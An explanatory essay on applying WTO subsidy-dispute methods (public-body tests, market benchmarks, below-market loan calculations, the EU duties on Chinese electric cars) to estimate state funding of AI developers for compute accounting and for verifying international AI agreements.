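# Measuring Hidden State Support for AI Developers with the Methods of Trade Subsidy Disputes

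## What subsidy disputes measure and what compute accounting needs

Only some government support for companies shows up in a budget. A ministry records a grant as spending. But when a state-owned bank lends at two percentage points below the going rate, both the bank and the borrower record an ordinary loan, even though the borrower pays less interest than it otherwise would. Support is hidden in a similar way when a city sells land below its market value, a utility gives one customer a special tariff, or a ministry overpays a supplier.

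Trade officials have estimated the size of this sort of support for decades. A country whose producers compete with subsidised imports may charge an extra import duty to cancel out the subsidy. To set the rate, officials find out what the foreign firm paid, estimate what the market would have charged, and take the difference. AI developers and data centre operators can receive help through the same channels, and governments worried about a rival's AI programme might well want a similar estimate. But people who study AI agreements mostly need a different number from the one trade officials calculate.

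### The four-part test

The *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* (1994), or SCM Agreement, is the subsidy treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO), the Geneva body that administers the main trade treaties. It took effect on 1 January 1995, and its opening articles contain a test that investigators work through in order.

They first look for a financial contribution, an act by which a state supports a firm. The WTO text's list includes grants, loans, share purchases, loan guarantees, tax that the state would normally collect but doesn't, supplies of goods or services, and purchases of goods. General infrastructure is exempt, so a public road that passes a data centre doesn't count.

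The contribution has to come from a government or a public body, which is an entity outside the government proper whose acts count as the government's. Some state-owned banks qualify, though lawyers still disagree about which ones. The text also covers cases where a government orders a private bank to do the lending.

There must also be a benefit, meaning that the firm is better off than it would have been on market terms. Article 14 sets a standard of comparison for each channel. For a loan, it is what the firm would pay on a comparable commercial loan that it could actually get. For shares, it is the usual practice of private investors in that country. For land, power or other supplies, investigators ask whether the state sold for "less than adequate remuneration", meaning below the market price. The result depends heavily on the benchmark, the market price or interest rate used for the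 comparison.

The last requirement is specificity, meaning that the subsidy must favour certain firms, industries or regions. A central bank's interest rate cut doesn't meet it, because the cut helps firms of every kind. Loans from a state fund that lends only to chip designers do. When a scheme looks open to everyone, investigators can check who got the money in practice, whether a few firms took most of it, and how officials used their discretion. Applying this requirement to an estimate of how much money reached AI would discard useful information, because a yuan from a general programme buys as many chips as a yuan from a targeted one.

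### Two routes to a finding

Most of the arithmetic comes from countervailing duty investigations, which the importing country runs itself. Domestic producers apply in writing with evidence of a subsidy, injury to their industry and a causal link between the two. The producers supporting the application must make more of the product than those opposing it, and at least a quarter of the country's output. The authorities then send questionnaires to the foreign firms, which get at least 30 days to reply. They may visit the firms if neither the firms nor their government objects. They drop the case if the subsidy is less than 1 per cent of the product's value. Otherwise they must finish within 18 months, and after a positive finding the country may impose a countervailing duty, an import duty that offsets the measured subsidy.

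In a recent case on solar cells, the US Commerce Department investigated subsidies to producers in India, Indonesia and Laos, while a separate agency, the US International Trade Commission, examined the injury to American industry. Imports from Laos had risen from zero in 2022 to about $336 million in 2024. Commerce announced its final findings against all three countries in September 2026.

A government can also complain about another government directly at the WTO. The two sides first consult, and if that fails, a panel of experts hears the dispute. WTO rules prohibit subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic goods over imported ones. To challenge one of these, the complainant needs evidence of the subsidy's "existence and nature" but does not have to prove harm. For other subsidies, it must show adverse effects on its own interests. A government that loses must withdraw the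 subsidy or, where harm was the issue, remove the harm. If it does neither, the complainant may retaliate.

The South Centre (2026), a think tank of developing countries, describes one such case in *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform*. China had complained about American tax credits that paid a bonus for domestic content, and on 30 January 2026 a panel ruled against the bonuses. A panel in such a case has to decide whether the credits depend on buying American goods, but it doesn't need to calculate what they are worth to each recipient. The United States appealed, according to *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*, a WTO news item reposted by Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. Nobody can hear the appeal, because the WTO's Appellate Body lost its last member in 2020 and governments have not agreed on replacements (MLex, *WTO complaints rose in 2025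 as members pursue reform, annual report says*, 2026).

A country may use both routes at once, but a footnote in the WTO text allows only one form of relief for the same effects in its home market. A government can also challenge another's countervailing duties at the WTO. China did this in November 2024, disputing the European Union's duties on Chinese electric cars and the subsidy calculation behind them. The US Trade Representative's page *Definitive Countervailing Duties on New Battery Electric Vehicles from China* lists the dispute as pending.

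### Whose side of the loan

The legal figure measures the firm's gain, though this was once open to argument. When Brazil challenged Canadian support for regional aircraft, including finance from a state export lender, Canada argued that a benefit could be measured by its cost to the government. Canada could point to an annex to the SCM Agreement that calculates subsidies by the "cost to the granting government".

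The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this in its 1999 report, *Canada – Aircraft*. It reasoned that a benefit needs a recipient, and that the treaty's own guidelines for calculation refer to the benefit "to the recipient". Canada's reading would also have exempted support that governments directed private bodies to provide, because the treasury might then spend nothing. The annex served only a separate rule that presumed harm once subsidies passed 5 per cent of a product's value. That rule had a five-year term and has since expired.

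One loan is enough to see what follows. Suppose a state-owned bank lends an AI developer 10 billion yuan at 3 per cent a year when a commercial lender would have charged 5 per cent. The subsidy amount, which is the benefit in money for a given period, is

subsidy amount = principal × (market rate − rate paid) = 10 billion × (5% − 3%) = 200 million yuan a year.

Gross state funding, which counts everything state bodies lend, invest or pay on any terms, is 10 billion yuan. The cost to the government is different again. If the bank pays its depositors 2 per cent, it earns 100 million yuan a year on the loan before expenses, so the state makes money on a loan that subsidises the firm.

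Here gross state funding is fifty times the annual subsidy amount, but fifty is an accident of the interest rates. With the market rate at 5 per cent throughout:

| Loan (yuan) | Rate the firm pays | Subsidy amount per year (yuan) | Gross state funding (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0% | 200 million | 4 billion |
| 10 billion | 3% | 200 million | 10 billion |
| 40 billion | 4.5% | 200 million | 40 billion |
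| 10 billion | 5% | 0 | 10 billion |

A finding of 200 million yuan a year is therefore compatible with 4 billion of state lending or with 40 billion. The problem is worse in the bottom row, because a state could finance an entire data centre programme on market terms and a competent subsidy investigation would report zero. It would also report zero for state share purchases at a fair price. The two figures agree only for a plain grant, since the firm gains every yuan the state pays.

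Trade cases can still be useful to someone who wants gross state funding. An investigator needs the principal to apply the formula, so the calculation must include this larger number even though the final duty rate doesn't show it.

### Why anyone would count computing power

Compute accounting means recording how much AI computing capacity exists and where, and checking that its declared uses add up to the total. This capacity consists of AI chips, the specialised processors that data centres use to train and run AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which considers how states could check each other's compliance with such agreements, splits the search for undeclared use into two parts. A verifier must establish whether known data centres are running anything large that their owners did not declare, and whether anyone has hidden data centres.

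For known sites the method is close to ordinary bookkeeping. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) contains a proposal for cloud companies to calculate each customer's use as

compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

and to check the sum against the chip-hours on their bills. To give a sense of scale, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation, perform about 10^25 operations. If verified uses fill nearly all of a site's capacity, too little remains for a secret training run, which is the reasoning in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). An owner could use the same sums to prove a negative. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) the example is a developer who wants to show that it never trained a model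 above some threshold.

Declared operations don't always match the operations chips perform. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so an operator might declare 10^25 operations when its chips did 1.5 × 10^25. An operator could also declare repeats that never happened, which would free chips for something else.

Baker and colleagues argue that states would go to this trouble because they may refuse to limit their own AI work if they can't trust others to do the same. A state that held back alone could fall behind. Even without an agreement, a government deciding how fast to move would want to know how much its rival is building.

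Money might help a verifier find hidden data centres, but it is an odd thing to track. Baker and colleagues compare six resources that a verifier could track: chips, data, algorithms, skilled people, electricity and water. They prefer chips, which are fairly specific to AI and take up a lot of physical space. Money isn't on their list and has neither property. But somebody must pay for a data centre even if nobody declares it, and an outsider can study loans and accounts without entering the building. If a rival's AI spending looks much larger than its declared chips could have cost, the gap is worth asking about.

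That comparison needs gross state funding plus any private investment. In the example above, the 10 billion yuan pays for chips and buildings, and the 200 million is the interest saved. Treating the 200 million as the developer's budget would understate it by a factor of fifty, even before converting yuan into chips.

### Goods, services and the missing AI case

Trade law has another gap where AI is concerned. The SCM Agreement covers subsidies to goods. Countervailing duties offset support for making or exporting "merchandise", and customs officers collect them when a product enters the country. Subsidies to services fall under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services, and the WTO's *Existing Multilateral Rules* (2023) describes the rules there as "less well developed". Twenty years after governments concluded that treaty, Sauve and Soprana counted its subsidy rules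 among the "loose ends".

A company that sells access to an AI model over the internet, or rents out computing time, is mostly selling a service. *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO*, an article in the *Yale Journal of International Law*, concludes that the existing rules therefore fail to deal adequately with harmful AI subsidies. The rules do cover goods, including servers, AI chips, and robots with models inside them. They can also apply when a state supplies cheap cloud computing to a car maker, because the computing helps to make cars and the list of financial contributions includes services that a government provides. They don't cover support for an AI developer whose own product isn't a traded good.

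The US Commerce Department's *U.S. Antidumping & Countervailing Duties* lists no subsidy case against an AI developer or over AI servers among its announcements from 1 September to 20 November 2026, which cover products such as railway tank cars, truck bed covers and wooden fence parts. The Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei counts 644 WTO disputes, and those numbered 639 to 643 concern steel, general tariffs, the EU's carbon border charge, and India's car and renewable energy sectors. The nearest recent WTO case is a Chinese complaint about Indian tariffs on information technology products and Indian incentives for solar energy. The WTO agreed in June 2026 to set up a panel on it, according to Business Recorder's *WTO body agrees to examine Indian solar tariffs, official says* (2026). The American and WTO lists can't rule out an earlier or later case, or one elsewhere,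 since the European Union and other importers run their own investigations.

Several measures that sound like AI subsidy cases are something else. In January 2026 the United States put a 25 per cent duty on a narrow band of advanced chips, but it did so under Section 232, an American tariff law separate from the subsidy rules, and it exempted imports for use in US data centres. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that, because of this exemption, 143.2 billion dollars' worth of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of the year with little duty paid. The US International Trade Commission is investigating 20 firms, including Foxconn, over power systems for AI servers, but the complaint concerns a patent, as Constantin (2026) reports in *US probes Foxconn, Luxshare over AI server power patents*. China's commerce ministry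 did announce an inquiry into American chip subsidies in January 2025, but the alleged victims were Chinese makers of mature-node chips, the older generations used in cars and appliances, according to *China Investigates U.S. Semiconductor Subsidies Over Market Harm* (Ahmad, 2025).

The gap makes support to AI harder to estimate. Where there has been no case, no investigator has sent the developer a questionnaire or asked its bank for the loan contract, so an outsider has to work out the principal, the interest rate and the benchmark from published accounts.

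## Which bodies count as the state and which prices count as market prices

Before calculating any subsidy from a cheap loan in an AI developer's accounts, an outsider has to determine whether the lender acted for the state and whether local interest rates and prices can serve as the benchmark. Governments have argued about both questions at the WTO for two decades, mostly over steel and timber. Depending on the answers, the same sale can count as a large subsidy or as none.

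### Ownership alone doesn't make a public body

The leading ruling on who counts as the state is the WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2011), known as DS379. China had challenged American countervailing duties on two kinds of steel pipe, woven sacks and off-road tyres. According to the US Commerce Department, the Chinese makers bought steel, rubber and petrochemicals too cheaply from state-owned suppliers, and the tyre makers got cheap loans from state-owned banks.

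Commerce had classed the suppliers as public bodies because the Chinese government held most of their shares. The WTO panel that first heard the case agreed, because it defined a public body as any entity that a government controls. The Appellate Body reversed the panel, holding that a public body must be an entity that "possesses, exercises or is vested with governmental authority". Under this ruling, a majority shareholding doesn't prove that a supplier is a public body, since a government can own most of a steel mill and still leave the managers to run it as a business.

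The Appellate Body was willing to accept evidence other than a law giving the entity its powers, such as a long record of performing government functions or signs that officials meaningfully control what the entity does. But the investigator has to look for that evidence. In some earlier cases Commerce had asked who owned a company, whether officials sat on its board, whether the government controlled its activities, whether it pursued government policies, and whether a statute had created it. This time it had asked only about ownership, so its finding on the suppliers failed.

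The WTO Appellate Body upheld the US Commerce Department's finding that China's state-owned commercial banks were public bodies. Commerce had shown that the state owned nearly the whole banking sector and that Chinese law required banks to lend "under the guidance of State industrial policies". It also had a Bank of China share prospectus stating that the government encouraged banks to limit lending to certain industries, and an OECD report that the government appointed the banks' chief executives. The Appellate Body was reviewing whether Commerce had enough evidence, and added that it might not have reached the same conclusion itself. The evidence described the banks in 2005 and 2006, so anyone analysing a loan to an AI developer in 2026 would need to check how the lender works now.

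The United States argued that a narrow definition of the state would let a government avoid the subsidy rules by privately giving orders to companies in which it holds shares. China replied that the treaty already covers orders to private firms under a separate rule. The Appellate Body accepted China's point and worried that a broad definition would lead investigators to treat any company linked to the government as the state without looking for proof. In practice, the American concern has some force for outsiders, because they can look up a company's main shareholder but have no public record of a phone call from a ministry.

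After losing, Commerce wrote a memorandum in 2012 that sorted Chinese companies into categories. It argued that China's constitution obliges the state to keep a leading role for state-owned business, and that certain kinds of state-invested firms are therefore public bodies. Commerce would decide case by case on firms that had significant state ownership and a place in a government industrial plan, and on firms with little or no formal state ownership. China challenged this approach in a dispute known as DS437. It argued that Commerce had to show a "clear logical connection" between a company's government function and the particular sale, which would mean showing that selling steel was itself a government function. The United States answered that the question is whether the entity is governmental. The WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2019), which closed the second round of that dispute,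 agreed with the United States on this point. Once an investigator has properly shown that a company is a public body, all its loans and sales count as the state's.

### Orders to private firms

The separate rule that China had in mind covers cases where a government "entrusts or directs" a private company to do the lending or selling. According to the Appellate Body, a government directs a company when it uses its authority over the company with some degree of compulsion, and entrusts a company when it gives it responsibility for a task. For example, a finance ministry directs a private bank if it orders the bank to refinance a failing chipmaker, and entrusts the bank if it hires it to run a state loan scheme.

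The burden of proof is heavier for a private company than for a public body, because the investigator must connect the government to the specific loan or sale instead of only proving the entity's status. The rest of the company's business still counts as private. There is no presumption in either direction, so the investigator needs positive evidence for either route.

A 2005 dispute over American duties on Korean memory chips shows what evidence can prove that a government directed private lenders. The US Commerce Department believed that the Korean government was behind a rescue of the chipmaker Hynix by its creditors, some of them private. The WTO's Appellate Body held that policy statements alone are not enough, and that direction would normally involve some form of threat or inducement. It also said the panel should have weighed the circumstantial evidence as a whole instead of dismissing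 it piece by piece. Direction can therefore be proved without a written order, but a five-year plan that praises an industry is not enough by itself.

### When an investigator may reject local prices

Article 14(d) of the SCM Agreement compares the price of goods and services that a state supplies with "prevailing market conditions" in the country of supply. These conditions include price, quality, availability and transport. The benchmark is normally what private sellers in that country charge for the same thing.

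This goes wrong when the state is such a large seller that everyone else follows its prices. Suppose a state mill sells steel at 3,000 yuan a tonne, and private mills also charge 3,000 because they would otherwise lose their customers. A manufacturer buys 10,000 tonnes from the state mill. The formula is

subsidy amount = quantity × (benchmark price − price paid)

and with the private price as the benchmark the answer is zero. If steel of the same quality would cost 3,600 yuan delivered from abroad, the answer is 10,000 × 600 = 6 million yuan. The investigator in the first calculation has in effect compared the state's price with itself.

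The Appellate Body dealt with this problem in 2004 in US – Softwood Lumber IV. Canadian provinces own most of the country's forests and sell the right to cut the trees, and the United States claimed that they sold it too cheaply. The Appellate Body ruled that private domestic prices are the primary benchmark, but that an investigator may use another after establishing that the state's predominant role as a seller has distorted those prices. It called this possibility "very limited". The replacement must also relate to market conditions in the country under investigation, so an investigator who uses a foreign price has to adjust it for things like quality and transport.

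In DS379, state-owned mills made 96.1 per cent of China's hot-rolled steel, a figure Commerce reached with substitute evidence because China had not supplied total output. Imports made up another 3 per cent. Commerce rejected Chinese prices and used world prices from a trade publication, SteelBenchmarker. China objected that the mills were profitable, that many were listed companies, that private investment was growing, and that numerous sellers competed at prices that varied by day and region. The Appellate Body thought Commerce's analysis of these points was "somewhat cursory". It let the decision stand because a state with 96.1 per cent of output is close to being the only seller, and other evidence then counts for less. It refused to name a share above which distortion follows automatically.

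The combined result is odd, since Commerce could reject Chinese prices because of the mills' market share as state-owned companies, even though it had not shown that the mills were part of the state. In the first round of DS437, China argued that only proven public bodies should count when an investigator asks whether the state has distorted a market. The WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2014) rejected this argument because a benchmark depends on whether market forces set the price, whoever charges it. For the same reason, investigators can't discard a price merely because a state-owned company charged it.

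Commerce then lost on all four products that the Appellate Body examined. The table lists them alongside the steel decision that Commerce had won three years earlier.

| Input and finished product | What Commerce relied on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hot-rolled steel for welded pipe (2011) | State-owned mills made 96.1% of output, plus a brief look at other evidence | Upheld |
| Stainless steel coil for pressure pipe (2014) | State-owned firms made about 82% of output, or 71% of supply with imports | Rejected |
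| Polysilicon for solar panels (2014) | 37 of 47 producers had state links | Rejected |
| Steel rounds for oil well pipe (2014) | Assumption that state firms dominated, after China withheld data | Rejected |
| Hot-rolled steel for line pipe (2014) | Assumption that state firms made all of it, after China withheld ownership data | Rejected |

Commerce lost a case in which it assumed a state share of 100 per cent, after winning one in which the share was 96.1 per cent, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern. In the four cases it lost, Commerce had not explained how a large share gave the state power over prices, or how private sellers had come to follow. The WTO Appellate Body suggested examining the types of company in the market, their shares, barriers to entry, and how the sellers behave.

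Commerce redid its analysis, and China challenged it again. China argued that an investigator may use foreign prices only if the government "effectively determines" prices at home. The United States said that other kinds of government interference could also distort domestic prices. In 2019 the WTO Appellate Body agreed with the United States on the law but ruled against it because Commerce had not adequately explained how government intervention had moved the prices of these particular inputs away from market levels. China had pointed to price data from Mysteel, a Chinese market information company, and to rapid growth in private steel investment. One of the three members dissented.

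The American defeats do not fully settle when foreign benchmarks can be used for China. China's terms of entry to the WTO give other members more room to use them when they have "special difficulties" with Chinese benchmarks, although members should first try to adjust the Chinese figures where practicable. The United States did not rely on this clause in DS379, so the Appellate Body did not rule on it. The dispute over benchmarks also covers interest rates, because Commerce had rejected Chinese lending rates and built a substitute from other countries' data.

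### Whether an undistorted market exists

Under countervailing duty law, as the WTO interprets it and Commerce applies it, the benchmark is the price in a market that the government action under investigation has not distorted. In *The Pitfalls of the (Perfect) Market Benchmark*, Wentong Zheng (2009) objects that this prefers "a perfect, yet non-existent, market over an imperfect, yet real, market". Governments everywhere affect prices by owning companies and resources, lending money and buying in bulk. Zheng points to the United States, where the federal government had taken 60 per cent of General Motors, lent 85 billion dollars to the insurer AIG and spent more than 425 billion dollars a year on purchases. Ordinary bargaining also affects prices, since an owner in financial trouble will accept less than one who can wait.

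But the law doesn't require a perfect market. The Appellate Body noted in 2004, and repeated in 2019, that Article 14(d) does not mention a "pure" market or one free of government intervention. A market with taxes, regulators and some state-owned competitors can still supply the benchmark as long as its prices respond to supply and demand. The DS437 rulings, which came after Zheng wrote, also put the burden of justification on whoever wants to reject actual prices.

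The reply works until an investigator rejects local prices. Zheng's problem then returns, because the replacement price has to represent what local prices would have been if the state had behaved differently, and nobody can observe that. In the steel example, choosing a benchmark of 3,300 yuan a tonne instead of 3,600 cuts the estimated subsidy from 6 million yuan to 3 million, and both benchmarks might be defensible. Estimates that rely on a foreign benchmark should therefore be ranges.

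### The European case on Chinese electric cars

The European Union has since applied these methods to a newer industry, Chinese battery electric cars. According to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2754* (2024), the European Commission opened its investigation on 4 October 2023 without a written complaint from European carmakers. It imposed provisional duties on 4 July 2024 and adopted the final ones on 29 October 2024.

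An outside analyst of AI subsidies has the same kind of evidence the Commission had when it opened its case, but can't demand companies' internal records. BYD, the Chinese carmaker, complained that the Commission's opening evidence consisted of media reports, audited accounts of holding companies, and lists of policies from older cases in other industries. The Commission answered that this was sufficient to open a case. It could then send companies questionnaires demanding internal records, and China's car industry association protested that it was asking for business secrets.

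The Commission examined a sample of three groups, BYD, Geely and SAIC. Tesla's Shanghai factory asked for an individual examination and got one, partly because its corporate structure was simple. The final duties, which come on top of the EU's ordinary 10 per cent car tariff, were:

| Company | Countervailing duty |
|---|---|
| Tesla (Shanghai) | 7.8% |
| BYD | 17.0% |
| Geely | 18.8% |
| Other companies that cooperated | 20.7% |
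| SAIC | 35.3% |
| Companies that did not cooperate | 35.3% |

The rate for other cooperating companies is a weighted average of the sampled companies' rates. China's government argued that the Commission had inflated this average by leaving Tesla out of the sample, while the Commission maintained that the sample represented the industry. SAIC's rate is more than four times Tesla's for the same product from the same country. A national average for AI developers could be just as misleading about any one of them.

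The duties have changed little since. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/330* (2026) exempts cars from Volkswagen's joint venture in Anhui province if they comply with an undertaking, which is a company's promise to sell on terms that remove the harm to European producers. The Commission had received no other formal offer of an undertaking since the final duties. The 20.7 per cent rate for other cooperating companies remains.

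### State funds, telecom operators and private clouds

There is no AI case yet, so the analysis has to draw on cases about steel, banks and memory chips. If a ministry creates a venture fund by decree, appoints its managers and tells it to invest in AI, the evidence resembles the evidence on the banks, and a public body finding looks safe. Many local Chinese funds are harder to classify because a city supplies part of the money, other investors supply the rest, and a hired manager picks the companies. An investigator would want to know who can dismiss the manager, whether officials sit on the investment committee, and whether the rules oblige the fund to back particular industries.

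Suppose a city puts 400 million yuan into a fund of 1 billion, private investors put in the other 600 million, and the fund invests all of it in one AI developer. Trade law treats the entire investment as the state's act if the fund is a public body, and none of it if the fund is private and the state did not direct it. Gross state funding is 400 million in both cases. An analyst who wants to know how much a state has put into AI should therefore count the state's contribution to the fund, whatever the fund's legal status.

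China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, China's big state-controlled telecom operators, run data centres and sell cloud computing. State ownership is easy to document but isn't enough on its own. An investigator could also show that the state appoints their senior executives and steers new data centres towards eight regional hubs under a national plan. Under the 2019 ruling, the investigator doesn't have to prove that renting out AI chips is itself a government function. If China had won its argument that a clear logical connection was required, evidence about an operator's role in the national telephone network might have been useless in a case about its data centres.

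Whether an operator counts as part of the state matters less in compute accounting than in a subsidy dispute. If an operator spends 20 billion yuan on AI data centres and an analyst wrongly classes the spending as private investment, the state's share comes out too low but the total is still right. The total would be too high if the analyst counted the money twice, once as a state loan to the operator and again as the operator's own spending.

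Private cloud companies such as Alibaba and Tencent are the hardest to classify. A plan that urges them to make computing cheap for start-ups is a policy statement, and after the Hynix ruling it proves little on its own. If officials instead press a company to sell one developer 100 million yuan of computing time for 50 million, and threaten its licences if it refuses, that looks like direction, and the 50 million discount could count as a subsidy. If the company offers the same discount to win a customer, there is no subsidy. The invoice would be the same in both cases, so an outsider who sees only the price should put zero at the bottom of the range of subsidy estimates.

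Whether Chinese prices can serve as benchmarks depends on what the developer is buying. The state owns all urban land, and state-owned grid companies deliver most of the electricity, so an investigator would have good grounds to question local prices for both. But private companies have a large part of the market for computing time. An 82 per cent state share of stainless coil was not enough to reject private prices without an explanation, so a smaller state share of cloud computing would not be either. The investigator would need evidence that the state operators' prices, rather than competition between private clouds, had pushed down private prices. American rental prices would then be an obvious substitute, but they would need adjusting because US export controls limit which AI chips Chinese clouds can buy, and an hour on a weaker chip is worth less.

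The tests work the same way outside China. The US Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large power producer, by statute, and its electricity helps run xAI's data centre in Memphis. It would be hard to argue that the authority isn't a public body. The price question is less clear, because the natural comparison is with nearby private utilities, and regulators set their rates, so Zheng's objection applies here as much as in Shanghai.

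The SCM Agreement is hard to apply to foreign state money. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, has invested in American AI ventures. The agreement refers to a government or public body "within the territory of a Member", so it is awkward to treat MGX's share purchases as an American subsidy. A count of American computing power still has to include the money, because it pays for chips in American data centres.

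## Loans and guarantees below market rates

For a state loan, the yearly subsidy under Article 14(b) of the SCM Agreement is the interest the firm saves:

subsidy amount = (benchmark rate − rate paid) × outstanding principal

The outstanding principal is the sum the firm still owes, so the subsidy shrinks as the firm repays. If a firm borrows 10 billion yuan for five years at 1.9 percentage points below the benchmark and repays 2 billion at the end of each year, the subsidy falls from 190 million yuan in the first year to 38 million in the fifth, for a total of 570 million. If it repays everything at the end of the fifth year, the total is 950 million.

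An outsider can often estimate a company's borrowing rate from its accounts by dividing the year's interest by the average debt. Data centres complicate this, because companies normally add the interest they pay during construction to the cost of the building instead of recording it as an expense. Suppose an operator owes 10 billion yuan, pays 400 million in interest and adds 140 million of that to the cost of a building. The income statement shows 260 million, so the operator seems to borrow at 2.6 per cent when it pays 4. An analyst who doesn't add the 140 million back will overstate the subsidy.

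Most disagreements are about the benchmark. Suppose a state-owned bank lends a data centre operator 10 billion yuan at 2.6 per cent. The benchmarks below are invented, but each reflects a different view of how risky the operator is.

| Benchmark | Borrower it would suit | Subsidy amount per year | Loan divided by subsidy amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | A large, very safe company | 60 million yuan | 167 |
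| 4.5% | A company with weak finances | 190 million yuan | 53 |
| 7% | A young company that might well default | 440 million yuan | 23 |

The subsidy rises more than sevenfold from the top row to the bottom, while gross state funding stays at 10 billion yuan. Inferring the size of a loan from a published subsidy is therefore also risky. If an investigator calculated a subsidy of 190 million yuan using a 4.5 per cent benchmark, an analyst who assumes a 3.2 per cent benchmark will infer a loan of about 32 billion yuan.

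### The search for a comparable loan

In DS379, the dispute over American duties on Chinese steel pipe and other goods, the WTO Appellate Body described how an investigator should choose a benchmark for a government loan. The best benchmark is a commercial loan to the same borrower, made at about the same time, in the same currency, and with a similar size, structure and maturity. If there isn't one, the investigator looks at less similar loans to that borrower, then at loans to other borrowers with similar credit risk, and adjusts for the differences. The investigator may construct a rate only if adjustments can't account for those differences.

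A loan from a state-owned bank can still be a commercial loan. An investigator who wants to reject a country's interest rates as a benchmark has to show that the state's role distorted them, and the fact that the state sets monetary policy isn't enough. The Appellate Body gave the example of a central bank that lends to banks at 1 per cent, while one bank offers a firm a loan at 4 per cent and another offers it at 3.5 per cent. The central bank influences both offers, but the two banks are still competing.

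The US Commerce Department rejected Chinese interest rates as a benchmark because most loans were priced close to the rate set by the government, foreign banks in China faced the same controls as domestic ones, and private Chinese banks did very little of the lending. The Appellate Body held that it was enough for these facts together to show a distorted market, rejecting China's argument that Commerce should have shown how each one pushed interest rates down. Commerce had mostly reused its findings from a case on coated paper that covered the previous year. The Appellate Body accepted this because so little time had passed, but doubted that Commerce could have done it after a longer gap. Anyone estimating the subsidy on a loan made in 2026 therefore needs recent evidence about Chinese banking.

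### The American proxy rate

After rejecting Chinese interest rates, Commerce built a substitute from the rates in 33 market economies that the World Bank classed as lower-middle-income, as China then was. It adjusted the rates for inflation, dropped those that looked anomalous, and used a regression to estimate how rates varied with the quality of government, measured by scores for factors such as political stability and the rule of law. It then put China's score into the regression equation to estimate what China's inflation-adjusted interest rate would be without the distortion.

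The WTO panel in DS379 accepted this proxy as "not unreasonable". The Appellate Body reversed that finding because the panel had reviewed the method too leniently. The panel had checked that the method was logical and the data sound, but it should also have asked whether Commerce had explained how the proxy approximated a loan that these Chinese firms could have got. Commerce had assumed that poorer countries tend to have higher interest rates, and the panel accepted this without testing it or citing evidence for it.

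The panel should also have compared the proxy with plausible alternatives. China had wanted Commerce to choose countries by their national savings rates, because savings determine how much money banks can lend. It argued that leaving savings out made the benchmark too high. Commerce replied that savings might explain why interest rates differ between countries, but that this was not useful when the government dominated China's financial system. I think China had the better economic argument, because plentiful savings can make loans cheap for everyone without a subsidy.

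The Appellate Body never decided whether the proxy itself was lawful, because the panel had established too few facts. A commentator in IELP Blog's *Did the China CVD panel open a Pandora's Box* (2012) argued that if two reasonable benchmarks can give different results, the panel should have checked that another reasonable proxy led to the same outcome.

Commerce's rules add a further step for risky borrowers. According to eCFR's *Identification and Measurement of Countervailable Subsidies*, a continuously updated online version of the regulations, Commerce asks whether the firm could have got a long-term loan from an ordinary commercial lender. If a private firm already has such loans without a state guarantee, that normally settles the matter. Otherwise Commerce looks at the firm's finances, cash flow and prospects, and if it finds the firm "uncreditworthy" it calculates the benchmark as

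i_b = [(1 − q)(1 + i_f)^n / (1 − p)]^(1/n) − 1

Here n is the length of the loan in years, i_f is the rate a creditworthy company would pay, q is the chance that such a company defaults within n years, and p is that chance for an uncreditworthy company. The formula gives the rate at which a lender expects to get back as much from the uncreditworthy company as from the creditworthy one. For a five-year loan with i_f at 4 per cent, q at 2 per cent and p at 40 per cent, the benchmark rate is 14.7 per cent.

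That is probably too high for many data centres, because the formula assumes a lender loses everything when a borrower defaults. Commerce's definition of default includes a late payment, and a lender can often seize the building and the chips. If the lender recovers half of what it is owed in each default, the benchmark in the example falls to 8.5 per cent.

Below-market loans can make up a small part of a duty. In its *Issues and Decision Memorandum for the Final Affirmative Determination* (2020) on Chinese wood mouldings, the US Department of Commerce added a premium to the benchmark interest rate for an uncreditworthy producer and still valued the subsidy from policy loans at only 0.46 per cent of sales.

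### The European method

The European Commission starts with China's loan prime rate, which is based on the rates that major Chinese banks quote for their best customers. It then adds a premium for the borrower's credit risk. Chinese rating agencies had given both Geely and SAIC the top rating, AAA, but the Commission considered Chinese credit ratings distorted and made its own assessment.

The European Commission judged that SAIC's profits, cash and debt supported a rating of BB, just below investment grade. It then lowered the rating to B because parts of the group had needed fresh capital or debt-for-share swaps, and the group had taken out loans to replace old ones. It also rated Geely B. China's government objected to both ratings, but the web page it cited in SAIC's defence gave the rating of a different company, a Latin American confectionery maker.

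To turn a rating into an interest rate, the Commission compares the yields of AA-rated and B-rated corporate bonds. Suppose AA bonds yield 5 per cent and B bonds 7.5 per cent. The B yield is half as high again, so the Commission raises the prime rate by half:

benchmark = prime rate × (1 + relative spread) = 3.0% × 1.5 = 4.5%

It does this separately for each loan, using the loan's date and length. China's government argued that the relative spread made no economic sense. Adding the difference in percentage points instead would give a benchmark rate of 3.0 + 2.5 = 5.5 per cent, which would raise the subsidy on the 10 billion yuan loan at 2.6 per cent from 190 million to 290 million yuan a year.

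The Commission conceded that banks usually quote their mark-ups in points, but argued that the underlying judgement is relative, and that a relative spread adjusts to each country's interest rates. A good objection is that a lender's expected losses from defaults don't shrink just because the central bank cuts rates. But when interest rates are lower in China than in the country where the bonds trade, the relative spread gives a lower benchmark, so the method China's government challenged could work in its companies' favour.

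The method has kept this basic form for years. Mueller's *Benchmarks (loans, provision of goods)* describes an earlier case in which the Commission treated every borrower as BB and added the matching premium to the standard local lending rate. The benchmark therefore kept a local element even though the Commission considered the local loan market unusable.

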